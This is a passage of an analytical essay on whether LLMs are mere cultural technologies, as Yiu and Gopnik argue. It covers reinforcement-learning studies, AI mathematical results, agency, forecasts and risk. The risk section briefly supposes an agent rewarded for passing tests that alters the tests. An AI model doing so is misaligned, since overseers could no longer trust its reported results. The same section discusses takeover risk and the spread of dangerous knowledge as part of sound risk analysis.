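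It is reasonable to count the failures of 2023 as evidence about text but not the successes of 2026, even though both sets of models had extra training. Text alone probably wasn't enough if a model failed even with that training, but when a model succeeds, we don't yet know which part of its training to credit.

Another reply is that mathematics is a special case, since a proof can be checked without observing or experimenting on the physical world. A model can write a proof in Lean, see where the checker rejects it and try again. A biologist has no such checker for a theory about a disease. This is a good reason not to infer from the autumn results that AI can discover new causes in nature. But it is a poor defence of the contrast between transmission and truth, because proposing something, having it rejected and revising it is a truth-seeking process even when a program does the rejecting.

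A defender could also point out that people chose the problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them, and Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model tried. Success is also rare on a test whose problems were fixed beforehand. On Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem.

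These figures show that the models fail far more often than the headlines suggest. But nobody else had solved the problems either, so a low success rate doesn't mean that the models are less capable than people. People chose the problems for the models, just as Yiu and her co-authors chose the children's task by telling them to draw a circle. If a child who uses the teapot to do so has innovated, then being given the problem doesn't rule out innovation by a model.

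Choosing worthwhile problems may still be something people do better. Moshkovitz expects mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI can check and carry out. Fortnow sees a different limit. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. In December, he repeated in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody should expect AI to settle it soon. He may be right, but people haven't found those techniques either. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI would be finding proofs itself within five years.

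### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

The reply about reinforcement learning depends on the models having learned something from the reward that they hadn't learned from text. Researchers have tested this by comparing a base model, trained only to predict text, with the same model after reinforcement learning.

The best-known study is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and gave each model many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

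1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. It will solve about 1% of the problems with one attempt each, but about 92% with 256 attempts each. If reinforcement learning then produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, the new model will score far higher than the base model with one attempt per problem, but lower with 256.

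Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already reach.

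Many people take this result as a criticism of reinforcement learning, but it also counts against Yiu's view. If the base model could already solve the problems, then it learned how from text, and the reward only made its successful attempts more frequent. To defend Yiu's view, one would have to show that reinforcement learning adds something the model had not already learned from text.

Later work suggests that it can. Liu, Diao and colleagues (*ProRL*, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. It then solved some kinds of problem that the starting model never solved, however many attempts the researchers gave it. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. However, the starting model had already learned from the output of a stronger reasoning model,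 so the comparison doesn't isolate what a model can learn from human text.

Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure because a base model given enough attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, particularly on competition problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. They counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. Under this stricter test, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent competition problems, even when both had many attempts.

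None of these studies settles the matter for discoveries. They used fairly small models and problems with known answers, whereas a proof of an open conjecture can run to many pages, with room for error on each. A base model assigns some probability to almost any text, including a correct proof, so in principle it would produce one given enough attempts. But if that would take longer than the age of the universe, it makes no sense to say the model already had the ability. A fairer test would be to take the base version of a model that has solved open problems and give it the same problems, proof checker and computing budget. If it solved a good share of them, training on human data would have been enough for such discoveries.

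### Whether anything could refute the claim

Yiu's claim may survive because no result could count against it. If every successful model was trained partly with rewards, a defender can always credit the rewards for its success. Developers now train all their leading models this way, so the claim may apply only to systems that nobody uses for research.

In their 2023 paper, Yiu and colleagues take whatever a text-only model can do as a sign of what people could learn by imitation. This works well for grammar but creates a difficulty when applied to discovery, because any success would be reclassified as imitation. If a model trained only on text refuted a famous hypothesis, this rule would imply that people can learn to refute famous hypotheses by imitation, and the model still wouldn't count as having innovated.

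But they also describe imitation as extracting knowledge that already exists in other people's minds, and this second definition can be used as a test. Nobody had the 3-SAT algorithm in mind before October 2026, so a model that finds such a thing has done more than imitate, however it was trained. Under that definition, the experiment with a base model could falsify the claim about human data. If "imitation" is broadened to cover whatever text-trained models manage to do, the claim becomes true by definition and can't be used to predict what they will do next.

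### Gopnik's statements in 2025 and 2026

Gopnik has kept to her view as the models have improved. In March 2025 she restated it in *Science* with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, now calling large models social technologies as well as cultural ones. In a Los Angeles talk that the John Templeton Foundation had reported by March 2026, she said that four-year-olds are incredibly good at thinking of something new, adults are not so good, and large models are "terrible."

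In the same talk she compared LLMs to the folktale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers supply the vegetables and the chicken. Human writing is the food and the model is the pot. But she added that combining everyone's ingredients gives something "different and richer" than anyone had before, which concedes a good deal. If the 3-SAT algorithm was made this way, then recombining what people know can produce discoveries that people had missed for decades, and we can no longer infer a model's limits from the fact that it recombines human knowledge.

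Gopnik gave her verdict months before the October results, and the replies discussed above are a defender's arguments, not quotations from her or Yiu. Her verdict hasn't held up as a general statement about thinking of something new, but it may still be right about the situations she studies, in which a child meets an unfamiliar object and has to find out what it does. GPT-5's success with the nexiom machine is some evidence against even this narrower claim, although the machine was simple and no children took part.

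She also told the audience that she would change her mind if a system could explore "the actual external world autonomously" and revise its beliefs as a result. A proof checker doesn't meet that condition, but a laboratory robot that chose its own experiments and changed its theory when they failed would come much closer, even if an LLM did its reasoning.

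## What the view implies about AI agency, forecasts and risk

### Whether LLMs are agents

Two statements about agency in the 2023 paper seem to conflict. Early on, Yiu and colleagues describe the habit of treating AI models as individual agents and debating their intelligence, and write that "this framing is wrong". Near the end, they say they aren't trying to decide whether LLMs are intelligent agents.

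The statements are consistent if the first is about which question to ask. Yiu and her co-authors want to know where a model's answer came from and whether text alone was enough to produce it, rather than whether a right answer shows that GPT-4 is clever. They can study this without settling what an agent is. They are wary even of the phrase "an AI" because it implies an individual, but they admit that this way of talking is hard to avoid. Their own title, which compares what children and models can do, is an example.

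The comparison with print and libraries changes the question, but it also implies an answer to the one the authors set aside, which is whether AI systems are agents. Nobody thinks a library is an agent, so anyone who fully accepts the comparison has already accepted that AI systems aren't agents either.

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans write in their 2025 *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that scaling won't change this. On their account, humans and other animals can perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models on new evidence, and come up with new goals. Yiu did not co-write the article, but it cites her paper.

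Farrell and colleagues compare large models with markets instead. Someone buying bread doesn't need to know about the harvest or the cost of diesel, because the price sums these up, though it leaves out nearly all the detail. A large model likewise sums up human writing and loses detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Farrell and colleagues think a chatbot seems like a person because people have always used invented characters to pass on information, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

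This may explain why people would see an agent where there isn't one, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to see one. The comparison also includes states and bureaucracies, which collect taxes and fight wars as well as summarizing information. Farrell and colleagues would say that we only talk about states as if they were agents. But a state that sets out to take its neighbour's land is dangerous in a way that a library isn't, so a social technology can pursue a goal.

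### How a text predictor can pursue goals

The opposing case starts from the training data. People wrote most of that text in pursuit of some goal, and inferring the goal makes it easier to predict what they do next. For example, a model that predicts a chess player's moves well probably has some representation of what the player is trying to do.

Developers then put the model in a loop. A program gives it a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing the next command. A file of notes serves as memory. Reinforcement learning rewards the runs that reach the goal, which makes the model more likely to take steps that work, including steps that nobody wrote down. Such a system still predicts text, but describing it as "trying to fix the bug" is a much better way to predict what it will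 do next.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considers current AI models untrustworthy, but in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he argued that developers could turn an honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the guarantees would hold in practice.

AI companies already use models as agents on a large scale. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the average OpenAI researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. Running time is weak evidence of the quality of the work. Anthropic uses a more informative measure, the share of work that Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026,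 up from under 1% in February. The estimate warrants some caution because it depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found out why a data pipeline had broken, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. It examined the system, acted on it, and used evidence to check its diagnosis. That covers most of what Farrell and colleagues expect of an agent, although Claude acted only inside a computer. Claude didn't come up with a new goal, but an employee whose boss tells them to fix the pipeline hasn't chosen the goal either, and the employee is clearly an agent.

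*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) argues more narrowly that it is a category error to see large models as *self-motivated* agents in the making. This claim is easier to defend, and Claude's repair of the pipeline is consistent with it. But the claim doesn't settle how well a model can pursue a goal that someone else has given it, which matters more for most forecasts and risks.

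### Forecasts

Yiu doesn't appear to have published a dated forecast of AI progress. None of the papers listed under *Research Interests* on her website is one, and the 2023 title includes "(yet)" but no date.

Yiu hasn't made this prediction herself, but her view suggests that AI will improve quickly where a computer can check the answers and more slowly where the knowledge has to come from acting in the world. The difference is how quickly a system can find out that a guess is wrong. A proof checker that takes a second per guess can reject 86,400 guesses a day, while an experiment on mice that takes a month can correct a theory only 12 times a year. Running a hundred such experiments at once gives more data, but no more chances to learn from one result before designing the next.

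The prediction could come true without giving Yiu's view much support, because anyone who knows how reinforcement learning works would expect fast progress on checkable problems, whatever they think of cultural technologies. The first half of the prediction also relies on her allowance for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a rough test by estimating how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. As The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

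The success rates by task don't fit the prediction well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A computer can time serving code and check its output, so one would expect agents to be good at writing it. Monitoring a training run takes more judgment about whether something looks wrong. Agents probably do better at monitoring because it is mostly routine, while writing serving code is hard engineering. Both kinds of work happen on computers, so these figures don't bear on the part of the prediction about the physical world.

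Interviews with OpenAI's researchers bear more directly on innovation. The researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas the study sampled from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. People were still ahead, but the change between the two models makes it risky to assume that they will stay ahead.

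Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, come closer to the inferred prediction. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

But they divide easy tasks from hard ones differently. These agents failed because it is hard to specify in advance what makes a good paper. They didn't need a body or a laboratory, since AI research happens on computers. A robot chemist that has to raise the yield of a reaction would help separate the two ideas. The prediction inferred from Yiu suggests slow progress, because the robot's knowledge has to come from the world, but if verification is what matters, progress will probably be fast, because success is easy to measure.

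Kapoor and colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while society changes more slowly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Slow effects on health therefore wouldn't show that AI can't innovate.

Farrell has come closer to making a forecast than Yiu has. In a post from August 2025, quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), he wrote that the view pushes "Singularity thinking to one side", and that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had begun to play down talk of artificial general intelligence. He was describing the mood at the time, which didn't last. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was warning that faster AI progress brought new dangers, and was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

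Slow progress in one area also might not stay slow. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, though this wasn't a controlled experiment. Faster work on well-defined problems could help people build the curious, exploring systems that Yiu thinks are missing. In 2023, she and her co-authors similarly wrote that better access to existing knowledge might stimulate human innovation "and perhaps the development of more advanced AI". So even if they are right about imitation, AI progress as a whole may not be slow.

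### Risk

Yiu and colleagues think LLMs may prove as transformative as print. They write that print contributed to the Protestant Reformation, and that its improvement in the eighteenth century was responsible for the best parts of the American Revolution and the worst parts of the French one. Print could have these effects even though a printing press can't discover anything. A pamphlet with no new ideas can still have this kind of effect if many more people can afford it and read it at about the same time.

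Farrell and colleagues say more about the risks. Large models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new, so heavy use of them could make a culture more uniform. The few companies that own the models may keep most of the gains, at the expense of the people whose writing the models learned from. Summaries can also mislead people who use them to govern. Before 2008, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building up. A health ministry that relied on an LLM's summaries of patient complaints could similarly miss a problem.

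On regulation, the four point to how societies responded to earlier technologies. Print led to libel law and peer review, and markets led to deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. People had to fight for these institutions and keep revising them. Gopnik has therefore endorsed a general case for building institutions around AI, but the article doesn't propose any particular law.

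The same article, which Gopnik wrote with three co-authors, has the clearest statement on existential risk to carry her name. They write that the story of large models as superintelligent agents "actively distracts from the real problems", whether enthusiasts or worriers tell it. They want to move policy away from "the existential fear of a machine takeover". But they don't call a takeover impossible, and they accept that an artificial system could one day have the capacities of an agent, since human brains do. They also accept that people can reasonably debate how much to worry about such systems now.

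According to Berkeley Talks' *Alison Gopnik on why AI is no match for a 4-year-old*, Gopnik said in a solo lecture at Berkeley in November 2025 that human-like intelligence would require a system that develops over time and that humans or other intelligent agents care for. She may be right, but a system can be dangerous without human-like intelligence.

An AI system can be dangerous without a child's curiosity or goals of its own. Some dangers require only that it transmit existing knowledge. If the instructions for growing a dangerous virus are scattered across papers that only a specialist could follow, a model that explains them to anyone who asks makes an attack easier without discovering anything. Other dangers require only the kind of trial and error that works in mathematics. An agent looking for a way into a bank's computers can try something, see whether it worked and try again.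 An agent rewarded for passing tests may find that the easiest way to pass is to alter the tests.

The cultural-technology view could reduce someone's estimate of the risk from autonomous AI. Suppose they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if systems built on LLMs can become capable agents, and at zero if they can't. If they are 50% confident that such systems can't, their estimate falls to 5%, which is still a very large risk. The agents of 2026 are a good reason to be less than 50% confident. The calculation also leaves out AI systems that aren't built on LLMs.

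The view doesn't lower other risks. Farrell and colleagues write that thinking of models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact", and that impact includes misinformation and the concentration of power. The view therefore changes which risks people should worry about more than it lowers the total risk.

One can also share their concern with institutions without denying that AI systems act as agents. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the picture of AI as something like a separate, highly autonomous species. Yet in 2026 Kapoor and colleagues took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They wanted many kinds of defence against AI risks, with alignment as only one, and called society's resilience the most neglected. Farrell and colleagues also give no evidence that fear of a takeover has drawn attention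 away from other harms. Some measures, such as having outsiders test a model before its release, would help with both.

### Yiu's recent work

Yiu writes on her website that she is "increasingly focused on the societal consequences of deployed AI". She wants to know how the way people interact with AI affects what they learn, and how values change as people and AI systems keep responding to each other. One of her current projects is about AI's effects on people's cognitive and behavioural health. These questions fit the view that LLMs are a cultural technology, but they matter just as much if LLMs are agents.

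In January 2026 Yiu gave a keynote in Singapore at a workshop on systems of AI agents. The organisers warn in FAST's *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory* that developers who study agents one at a time will underestimate the agents' capabilities and risks, because much of the important behaviour comes from how agents interact. They add that the LLM inside an agent has neither the rationality of the ideal agents in economic theory nor the emotions and culture that shape human behaviour. Speaking at their workshop doesn't commit Yiu to these views.

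In May Yiu was a guest on the podcast of the AI Capabilities and Alignment Consensus Project. Her appearance doesn't show how worried she is about existential risk, and Gopnik's signature on the *Science* article can't be taken as Yiu's opinion.
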